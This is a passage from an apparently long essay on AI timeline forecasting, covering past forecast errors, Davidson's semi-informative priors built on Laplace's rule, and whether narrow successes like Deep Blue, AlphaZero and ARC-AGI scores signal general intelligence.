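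Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of how fast algorithms had improved at the image-recognition task that made AlexNet famous. That task was easy by then, and researchers had already found most of the large efficiency gains. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. She had said she was least sure of this estimate. The case suggests that one wrong number can make a forecast wrong by years, even if most of the model is right.

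### Do the errors have a direction?

In the table below, "too fast" means that the forecasters expected more progress than there was.

| Forecast | Expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | Too fast by 30 years |
| Good, 1962: machine that designs better machines | 1978 | Not by 1978 | Too fast, probably by decades |
| Survey, 1972: adult human level (estimated median) | About 2014 | Not by 2022 | Too fast by at least 8 years |
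| Expert survey, 2016: 12 milestones that missed | Various | By 2023 | Six too fast, six too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2021: MATH | 13% | 50% | Too slow by 37 points |
| Superforecasters, 2021: MMLU | 57% | 68% | Too slow by 11 points |
| Expert survey, 2022: five milestones | 4–10 years | About 3 months | Too slow by 4–10 years |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast by 7 points |
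| AI Digest survey: Cybench | 62% | 82% | Too slow by 20 points |
| AI Digest survey: OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow by 13 points |
| AI Digest survey: revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow by nearly half |
| *AI 2027*: pace of progress in 2025 | 100% | About 65% | Too fast by about half |
| Expert panel, 2025: hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow by at least 19 points |

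Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too slow than too fast. It is tempting to correct for this by raising new forecasts, and the survey for 2025 offers a way to test the idea. On MMLU in 2021, the actual gain was 1.85 times the forecast. Someone who had noticed this might have multiplied every gain that the respondents expected in 2025 by 1.85:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | After the correction | Result |
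|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 102% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 85% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 90% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 54% | 40.7% |

The correction improves one forecast and makes four worse, pushing one of them above the maximum possible score. A correction based on MATH, where the actual gain was seven times the forecast, would be far too large. Forecasters had also seen the 2022 results and had probably already raised their expectations, in which case the correction adjusts for the same underestimate twice.

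Moving every date later to correct for errors like Simon's and Good's does not work either, since it would have made the 2022 survey's answers even worse. The errors also depend on who is forecasting. For 2025, the survey's respondents were too slow about as often as they were too fast, while *AI 2027*, which predicted more progress, was too fast on most of its measures. Even on a single subject, the direction of the errors has changed. Metaculus forecasters slightly overestimated AI's economic indicators in the years to 2023, while the 2025 respondents badly underestimated revenue.

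Alexander argues against such corrections on other grounds. Many forecasters already try hard to correct for their own biases. A reader who shifts a forecast because "experts always overhype AI" replaces the forecasters' considered judgement with a quick one, and another reader can just as easily shift it the other way because experts are always too conservative. He would rather keep the forecast and treat it as very uncertain in both directions. This is sound advice for surveys and forecasting sites, where individual errors partly cancel out, but it is less convincing for a forecast from a single company founder with something to sell.

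Every forecast of general AI that has come due was too early. This is the strongest case for a correction, but it would be true even if the forecasters had no bias. Suppose that in 1972 a hundred people had given dates spread evenly on both sides of the true one, whatever it turns out to be. Until general AI arrives, only the early forecasts can come due, all of them fail, and no forecast can be shown to be too late. The 2022 survey had the opposite problem, since a grader in 2023 could find only forecasts that had been too slow. To learn whether people tend to predict general AI too early, we would have to count the forecasts whose dates are still ahead as well as those that have failed.

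## How much should decades without general AI lower the odds?

Researchers began trying to build general AI in 1956 and had not succeeded by 2020. Each year of failure makes it a little more likely that the task is hard, which lowers the odds of success in the years that follow. How much the odds fall depends mostly on how hard the task looked before anyone started.

### Laplace's rule of succession

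The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on every day so far. The share of past days with a sunrise is a poor answer, because someone who had seen two sunrises would be certain of a third. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. This leads to his rule of succession:

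chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, we estimate the chance of another sunrise as if we had seen one extra success and one extra failure before the first day. After two sunrises, the chance of a third is 3/4.

For AI, a trial can be a year of research and a success the arrival of general AI. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, counts 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020. The rule then gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021, 1/67 for 2022 if 2021 fails, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

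65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%, which leaves 20% for general AI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high, because the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in 1957, the first year of trying, and 91% within the first ten years. The rule assumes that we know nothing about the task. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, Davidson points out that it would give the same odds for building a ladder to the moon as for touching a goat. But people in 1956 already knew that very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in a year.

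Laplace's rule starts from a bad assumption, and sixty-four failures don't correct it. Under the rule, those failures are the only reason to doubt that general AI will arrive next year, but a sensible person in 1956 would have had reason to doubt it was a year away before seeing any of them. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. The rule gives roughly even odds that it will be gone within another month, but we know that most buildings last much longer.

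The answer also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of general AI in the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials.

### Starting from lower odds

Davidson keeps the trials but replaces the even odds with a first-trial probability, the chance one would have given the first trial of succeeding before seeing any fail. His model has three other inputs: the trials' start date, the definition of a trial, and the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures change the estimate. His definition of AGI also requires it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

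With one virtual success, as in Laplace's rule, the mathematics is simple. Laplace's even odds are equivalent to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A first-trial probability of 1/100 is equivalent to one imaginary success and 99 imaginary failures. In general, the number of imaginary failures is

b = 1/(first-trial probability) − 1

After n real failures, the chance that the next trial fails too is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). To get the chance that the next m trials all fail, we multiply m such fractions:

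(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m)

Each denominator except the last cancels with the numerator after it, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance of success somewhere in the next m trials is therefore

m/(b + n + m)

For the years 2021–2036, n is 64, the number of past years without general AI, and m is 16, the number of years in the forecast. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, b is 299 and the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Without the 64 years of failure, it would have been 16/315, or 5.1%. On these assumptions, six decades without general AI lower the estimate by less than one percentage point.

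| First-trial probability | Chance in 16 years, ignoring the failures | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures | How likely the 64 failures were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% | 61% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 82% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 94% |

Someone who gave even odds in 1956 should change their mind a great deal after the decades of failure that followed, while someone who gave 1/1000 expected those failures and learns almost nothing from them. Davidson concludes that the long wait is a good reason not to be confident that general AI will arrive soon, but a poor reason to think it very unlikely. In his model, someone can only arrive at a 1% chance of general AI by 2036 if they thought in 1956 that it would probably take many centuries.

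The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the result. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) is otherwise a clear guide to the model, but it gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is his result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have meant a 50% chance of general AI by 1980.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

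Nobody can observe the first-trial probability, so Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, or sets of comparable cases:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
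| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other ambitious technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he lists eleven successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century, which the formula converts to 1/300.

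The second class has only two clear members, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two in 10,000 years would suggest a tiny chance per year, but Davidson assumes that such a change is more likely in years when technology in general improves faster, which raises the odds for modern times. The third class limits how optimistic the estimate can be, because giving every ambitious technology generous odds would mean predicting far more breakthroughs than actually happen. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building general AI.

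He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply. Anyone who groups general AI with those ambitions will want a much lower number.

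The first-trial probability should be the estimate someone would have given in 1956, but everyone who chooses it now knows that general AI did not arrive in the twentieth century. If that knowledge makes 1/300 seem more natural than 1/50, the model counts the same failures twice.

### When the trials start

The Dartmouth workshop is the natural place to start counting the years without general AI, but there are arguments for other starting points. A computer with roughly the power of a human brain first cost as little as a billion dollars around 2000. Philosophers began trying to describe reasoning as a system of symbols around 1650. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC.

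| Start of trials | Chance by 2036 if the first-trial probability is 1/100 | Chance by 2036 if it is 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% |

The last row is misleading because it gives a Bronze Age year the same chance of producing general AI as 2020. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as 139 to 220 trials. At 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then about 3%.

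The number of virtual successes reflects how sure a person is of the first-trial probability. Suppose that probability is 1/100 and fifty trials fail. With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds falls to 1/150. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, which would suit someone who knew of many closely similar projects. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which would suit someone who thought the task was either very easy or almost impossible. Davidson prefers values between a half and one. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, using a half instead of one lowers the chance of general AI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

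### Counting effort instead of years

A year when a handful of people worked on AI probably didn't have the same chance of success as a year when tens of thousands did. Davidson therefore tries defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far. His benchmark is 4.3% a year, the average growth in the number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014, so a field that grows at that rate gets one trial a year.

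In his preferred source, the number of AI papers grows by about 11% a year, so each year counts as roughly 2.6 trials. The 64 years to 2020 then contain about 164 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 contain about 41 more trials. The formula gives 41/(299 + 164 + 41), or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years. Faster steady growth would raise the estimate further, but never above 16/80, or 20%, because it adds past failures as well as future trials.

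In the third version, a trial is a 20% increase in the computation used for the largest training run, on the theory that computing power drives progress more than time does. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took almost 10^18 times as much computation as a dollar bought in 1956, which amounts to about 220 trials. Davidson expects the price of computation to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If the largest training run then costs $100 million, there will be about 42 more trials and the chance of general AI by that year is 7%. If it costs $100 billion, there will be about 80 more and the chance is 13%.

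The size of the step is uncertain. Davidson derived it from an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which one doubling of research was worth about as much as five and a half doublings of computation. If the right number is ten, each doubling of computation counts for less, and the two estimates fall to about 4% and 8%.

Other versions of the computation model give higher probabilities. One version assumes that general AI could not have arrived before a training run used as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks. That happened only recently, so almost all the failures since 1956 don't count. Davidson averages four such approaches to get 15%.

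His overall estimate starts with a 30% weight on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on the possibility that general AI can never be built. He then shifts weight towards the versions under which the failures up to 2020 were most likely. This gives an 8% chance of general AI by 2036, though he considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%.

If AGI might be impossible, someone who was more optimistic about it in 1956 can end up more pessimistic after decades of failure. Suppose a person began with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/10 if it is possible. After 64 years without AGI, they should be 67% sure that it is impossible and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 5.9%. Someone who began with the same 20% but a first-trial probability of 1/50 should put that chance at 7.9%.

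### What the model ignores

Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956. Every year this person hears only how much research and computation went into AI and whether general AI exists yet. They don't know that a computer has beaten the world chess champion or that ChatGPT exists. The 8% is the probability such a person might reasonably assign at the start of 2021. It is a starting point to be raised or lowered by evidence about how good AI systems have become, not a current forecast.

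In 2021 Davidson thought this evidence lowered the odds of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near it. Assuming AGI does not arrive by 2025 lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. In late 2026 the same kind of evidence may well raise the odds. The simplest version of his model ignores such evidence and would give the same answer if language models had never been invented. It uses only a first-trial probability and the number of failed years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 failed years by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI in the following ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

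It also seems wrong to give each year the same chance of success, since general AI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1990. Davidson checked this by supposing that general AI requires several separate achievements, each with its own trials. If the chance of success in the first hundred years is held fixed, the figure for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability shifts from the early years to the later ones.

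This works only because his person in isolation has no idea how many of the achievements remain. For all they know, there is just one left. Someone with good reason to think that many remain should give a lower number.

### Booms as trials

People who bring up the AI winters usually count booms instead of years. Laplace's rule also applies to booms. After three failed booms, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(3 + 2), or 20%.

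But it isn't clear that there were three booms. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson lists booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. His list starts before there were electronic computers and omits the 1980s, the best-known boom. The usual histories have two, one before the mid-1970s and one in the 1980s. If Haigh is right that there was no winter in between, those two might be one long boom. One could also count five, by treating machine translation, early neural networks, general problem-solvers, expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation as separate booms.

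This matters a lot under Laplace's rule, which again gives even odds to the first trial. We can instead choose a first-trial probability for booms that matches the one for years. If a boom lasts twenty years (an invented round number), a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year gives the first boom a chance of 20/319, or about 1/16. The number of booms then hardly matters:

| Failed booms so far | Next boom succeeds: Laplace's rule | Next boom succeeds: first-trial probability of 1/16 |
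|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 25% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 14% | 4.8% |

Counting booms adds no evidence that the years didn't already contain. It groups the same failures into larger units.

Booms also differ in size. According to Davidson, spending on computation for the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. If we count trials by computation, a few years like those contain more trials than a decade of slow growth.

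### Hanson's outside view

Hanson, whose survey of specialists implied that human-level AI was centuries away, argues from past AI booms rather than from Laplace's rule. In the interview with AI Impacts, he argued that the main evidence people offered in every boom was demonstrations of machines doing things they had never done before. People were impressed, but general AI did not follow. In 2019 the great demonstration was AlphaGo. Hanson accepted that it was a larger jump than usual, but thought that computing had produced comparable jumps over the previous seventy years. He asked what evidence showed that this boom was different, and he put human-level AI at least a century away.

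He is right that being impressed is weak evidence. People will be impressed by the best new systems whether general AI is five years away or a hundred, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. But the systems themselves could still be strong evidence. A program that can do many more kinds of task than its predecessors might be much more probable if general AI is near, even if people are no more excited about it than they were about earlier programs.

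Hanson also argued that progress is rarely "lumpy", meaning it rarely comes in a few big jumps. Most innovation consists of many small improvements. The speed of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly. Suppose the average wait for general AI is two hundred years. If it could come in a single leap at any time, the chance would be about 1 in 200 each year. If it comes gradually and we are only halfway, the chance of completing the other half in the next five years is much lower than that.

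Davidson's person in isolation cannot know whether the field is halfway to general AI, but Hanson thought we could make a rough guess, because AI researchers with long and broad experience all said that general AI was not close. His long timeline therefore depends partly on a judgement about the technology, made before GPT-3 and ChatGPT, as well as on how the boom looked from outside.

The outside view also depends on the choice of reference class. Every earlier AI boom failed to produce general AI, but many of the ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields set out to build were built. Neither class is obviously the wrong choice for judging today's effort. But the class of earlier AI booms could not have contained a success, because if one had produced general AI, nobody would still be asking when it will arrive. Before 1900, every attempt at sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air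 machine had likewise failed.

Hanson himself said that past experience stops being relevant if the "regime" changes, for example the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives involved. Many people think large language models are such a change. But in Davidson's formula, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, ignoring the failures before 2021 only raises the chance of general AI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.1%. So someone who expects general AI soon needs more than an argument that expert systems were too different to matter. They also need a reason to give each new year a much better chance than 1/300.

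Suppose forecasters restart the count after AlexNet's victory in 2012 and count each of the 14 years from 2013 to 2026 as a failed trial. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of general AI in the following ten years is 3%. With 1/20, it is 23%. The first-trial probability accounts for the entire difference, and any reason to prefer 1/20 has to come from what the new systems can do and how they do it, not from the record of earlier booms.

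## Does success at narrow tasks show progress toward general intelligence?

If the case for general AI arriving soon depends on what new systems can do, it matters whether success at one task is evidence of likely success at others. The founders of AI thought it was. Muehlhauser suggests that they were optimistic partly because they thought solving chess might be roughly equivalent to solving AI in general. He quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who wrote in 1983 that the young researchers of the 1950s and 60s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them.

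Feigenbaum and McCorduck also noted that many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else and that many brilliant people play chess badly, an objection that looks obvious in hindsight. The deeper problem with the belief was the assumption that a machine could only play great chess by doing what a great player does, such as planning, judging and learning from mistakes.

### How Deep Blue won

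IBM's Deep Blue played great chess mainly by searching. A program of this kind lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, down to some depth. It scores every final position and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means scoring 35^6 positions, or about 1.8 billion.

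The program can skip most of these positions. Suppose it has found a move that guarantees an even game, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win its queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because one good reply is enough to rule it out. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000 if the program happens to check the best moves first.

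Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who designed Deep Blue, reported in 2002 that it examined 100 to 200 million positions a second on 480 chess chips. The chips scored each position on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. The team tuned many of the scores by hand and had grandmasters help with the program's library of openings.

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. The pruning it used to narrow its search works in other two-player games too, but its custom chips and the 8,000 features it used to evaluate positions were no use outside chess. John McCarthy complained in *Science* that year that chess research had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the century breeding fruit flies to race.

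The victory was very weak evidence about how close general AI was. Computers were getting faster every year, so search would probably have beaten the world champion around then whether general AI was twenty years away or two hundred.

### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

Watson looked more promising, because the clues in *Jeopardy!* cover almost any subject and are full of puns. In 2011 it beat the quiz's two most successful players. For each clue, it searched a large store of text for possible answers and scored each one with more than a hundred methods. One method might check whether the answer was a river when the clue described one, and another whether the dates fitted. Watson had learned from thousands of old clues how much weight to give each score, and it buzzed in only when its confidence in an answer was high enough.

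This design suited a quiz whose answers are short and already in print. IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment has to find the relevant facts in years of notes, and there may be no published answer for that combination.

IBM nevertheless chose medicine as one of Watson's next fields. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began work in 2012 on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors. A University of Texas audit found that the project had cost $62 million, and the hospital shelved it without using it to treat patients. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

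The auditors said they were not judging whether the system worked, and they mostly criticised how the hospital had handled the contracts. MD Anderson had also changed its medical-records software midway, and the adviser did not work with the new records. MYCIN too had failed to reach patients for reasons that had little to do with its advice. But specialists at another hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, spent years training a related Watson product on one cancer after another, so the abilities that won the quiz did not carry over to medicine without much more work.

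### The first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI projects tended to succeed quickly on a simple version of a problem and then stall. He thought researchers took the early success to mean that they only had to keep going. Muehlhauser considers this the most substantive critique of its time and guesses that it would have persuaded him.

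Dreyfus returned to the argument in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The first-step fallacy is the assumption that a limited early success is the first step on a continuous path to the final goal. He quotes his brother Stuart, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is a few metres closer and could get closer by finding a taller tree, but it will never reach the moon by climbing trees.

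An early success at a narrow task doesn't guarantee progress toward general intelligence, but such progress may still follow. The Wright brothers' first flight covered 37 metres, and sixteen years later an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic without stopping.

Chess is an example of both. Programs improved fairly steadily for decades, and one beat Dreyfus himself in 1967. The weak programs of the 1960s were therefore a first step towards the world championship, though not towards general AI. Anyone who says that something is or isn't a first step needs to specify the goal.

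*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes four fallacies that make people too optimistic about AI. The first is to assume that success at a narrow task is progress toward general intelligence. Mitchell points out that people described Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 in turn as steps toward something much bigger. Another fallacy is to describe programs with words that imply human abilities. In 1976 Drew McDermott warned against such "wishful mnemonics", giving the example of a programmer who calls part of a program UNDERSTAND in the hope that it will. Benchmark names cause the same problem. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension", a program that passes it seems to comprehend what it reads, even if the test only required it to pick out the right phrase from a paragraph.

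### Moravec's paradox

Mitchell's remaining fallacies include the belief that what is easy for people must be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Deep Blue, for example, could beat Kasparov at chess, but a member of its team had to move the pieces. Moravec explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving but very little time to develop abstract reasoning.

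The paradox matters because we are used to judging people by their hardest achievements. Someone who plays chess like a grandmaster can almost certainly also hold a conversation and make a cup of tea, but we have to check whether a machine that plays as well can do those things.

Moravec's examples are somewhat out of date, since programs now recognise objects in photographs very well. But their abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored badly on puzzle games that untrained people can solve.

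### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, gave a more exact account of what a single success leaves out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full definition is long, but it comes to roughly this:

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

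Developers can get a program to almost any level of skill at one task by increasing the denominator in Chollet's measure, through more built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. Deep Blue's builders relied on built-in knowledge, giving the program 8,000 features. To see the effect of practice, suppose two programs become equally skilled at a new game, one after ten million practice games and the other after a thousand. The second is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure because it needed only a ten-thousandth of the experience.

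Not everyone needs to accept this definition of intelligence. An employer wants to know what a system can do, and a system that needed enormous resources to learn every job could still do every job. But the resources needed for learning matter for forecasting. Mastering ten tasks may well be a sign that the next thousand will come soon if each new task takes fewer resources than the last, but not if each takes just as many.

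### Methods that carry over to new tasks

The best reply to the sceptics is that some later systems did make new tasks much cheaper. DeepMind's game-playing programs show it clearly, because each needed less from its builders than the one before:

| System | Games | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Chess | The rules, about 8,000 features and special chips |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | The rules and about 160,000 games between people |
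| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | The rules |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) | The rules of each game |
| MuZero (2019) | The same three and 57 Atari video games | The moves available and the score |

AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who will win. A search then explores those moves. The program plays against itself, and after each batch of games it adjusts the network so that its suggestions better match the search results and its estimates better match the outcomes of the games. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. Nothing in this procedure is specific to chess. MuZero also learns to predict the consequences of its moves, so nobody has to program the rules into its search.

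AlphaGo's win over a Go champion was, by itself, no better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's win at chess. It became better evidence when almost the same method worked on chess and then on video games.

MYCIN's engine also worked in new fields, but people had to write new medical or engineering rules each time. To learn a new game, AlphaZero needed only its rules and a great deal of computing power.

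AlphaZero's success at chess and Go is limited evidence of progress toward general intelligence. It trained a new network from scratch for each game, so what it learned about chess was no help with Go. It also played about 44 million games of chess against itself, far more than any person could play in a lifetime, so by Chollet's measure it was not very intelligent. Unlike most jobs, these games also have a score and let a program easily practise millions of times.

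Language models removed the first limit. GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic with a single network. A user only had to put a few examples of the task in the prompt, without retraining the model. In 2021 IEEE Spectrum still called it laughable to ask an army's road-clearing robot to make coffee, because deep-learning systems "are built for narrow purposes" and can't transfer their abilities. That was accurate for the robot, but GPT-3 was already an exception.

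GPT-3's arithmetic also shows how uneven this generality was. OpenAI's researchers reported that it got every two-digit addition right, but only about 80% of three-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones. A person who understood the method for adding two-digit numbers would do much better on five-digit ones.

One could object that GPT-3 only seemed general because its training text contained examples of almost everything people asked it to do. In that case, it had learned thousands of narrow skills at once and might fail on a task that nobody had written about. To answer this objection, we need to know what the skills have in common and how models perform on new tasks.

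### Do scores on different tests rise together?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a common factor, usually called *g*, the single number that best accounts for the correlations. If language models have a common factor too, a higher score on one test, unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess, is evidence of higher scores on the rest.

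Language models do seem to have a general factor of ability. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found that models that did better on one test tended to do better on the others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the differences between models on a set of standard benchmarks. But Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three factors to explain the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

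This is evidence against the view that narrow skills are unrelated, but it is weaker than it looks. Older schoolchildren have bigger feet and know more words than younger ones, so shoe size and vocabulary are correlated even though neither affects the other. Model size and the amount of training may similarly raise a language model's scores on many skills at once. Suppose models learn spelling and arithmetic by entirely separate means, and every tenfold increase in training adds ten points to each score. Across models with different amounts of training, the two scores will be perfectly correlated, although neither skill helps the other.

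Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, scores on the common dimension rise steadily with the computation used in training, which fits this explanation. Human brains vary in size much less than models do, so the differences between people that produce *g* are not mainly differences in scale. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has learned.

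A common factor also describes only the tests that went into it. Those studies included no robots and no tests that lasted for weeks. A factor built from exam questions would not have reflected GPT-5's inability to store new long-term memories.

Some forecasts don't depend on why the scores rise together. If more training raises them all, developers who keep adding training can expect broad improvement for as long as that pattern holds. Forecasts about new kinds of task depend heavily on the reason, because general problem-solving would help with those tasks and a larger stock of separate skills might not.

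### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed a benchmark, ARC-AGI, to tell the two apart. It was first published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old ones should help little. The tasks need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest based on the benchmark, two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

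GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, and in 2024 GPT-4o still scored only about 5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. This success did not carry over to the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. Every task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public, but the released version of o3, a different model from the preview, scored 3.0% in May 2025.

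The low scores did not last either. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 90.4% for Claude Opus 5, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0% for its own GPT-6 Astra.

A system can get a modest score on ARC-AGI-2 without being general. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), a self-published paper, describes a program with no neural network. Guided by hand-written knowledge about shapes and objects, the program searches for a short sequence of operations that turns the input grid into the output grid. It scored 13.33% on the public tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. That is more than four times o3's score, although the two sets of tasks are not quite comparable. Unlike o3, the program can't write essays or software.

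### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaced the grids with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each game comes with no instructions, rules or stated goal, so a player has to learn by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People solved all the games.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring at launch. For each level, the score is

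(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%, not 10%. A score below 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model failed more than 99% of the levels, since it may have finished some of them very inefficiently. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would not have scored 100% either. If that player took 100 actions and a typical one took 150 (invented numbers), the typical player would score 44%.

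In the revised edition of ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives no better results for the next two models. After that, scores rose very quickly:

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
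| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

These scores come from ARC Prize's own set-up, now called the Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it has and what it remembers. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra scored 99.9% in a run with the Provider Adapter harness, which carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

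The choice of harness affected the score more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting. TNW also admits that its first report compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between the two models' scores on the Standard harness, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

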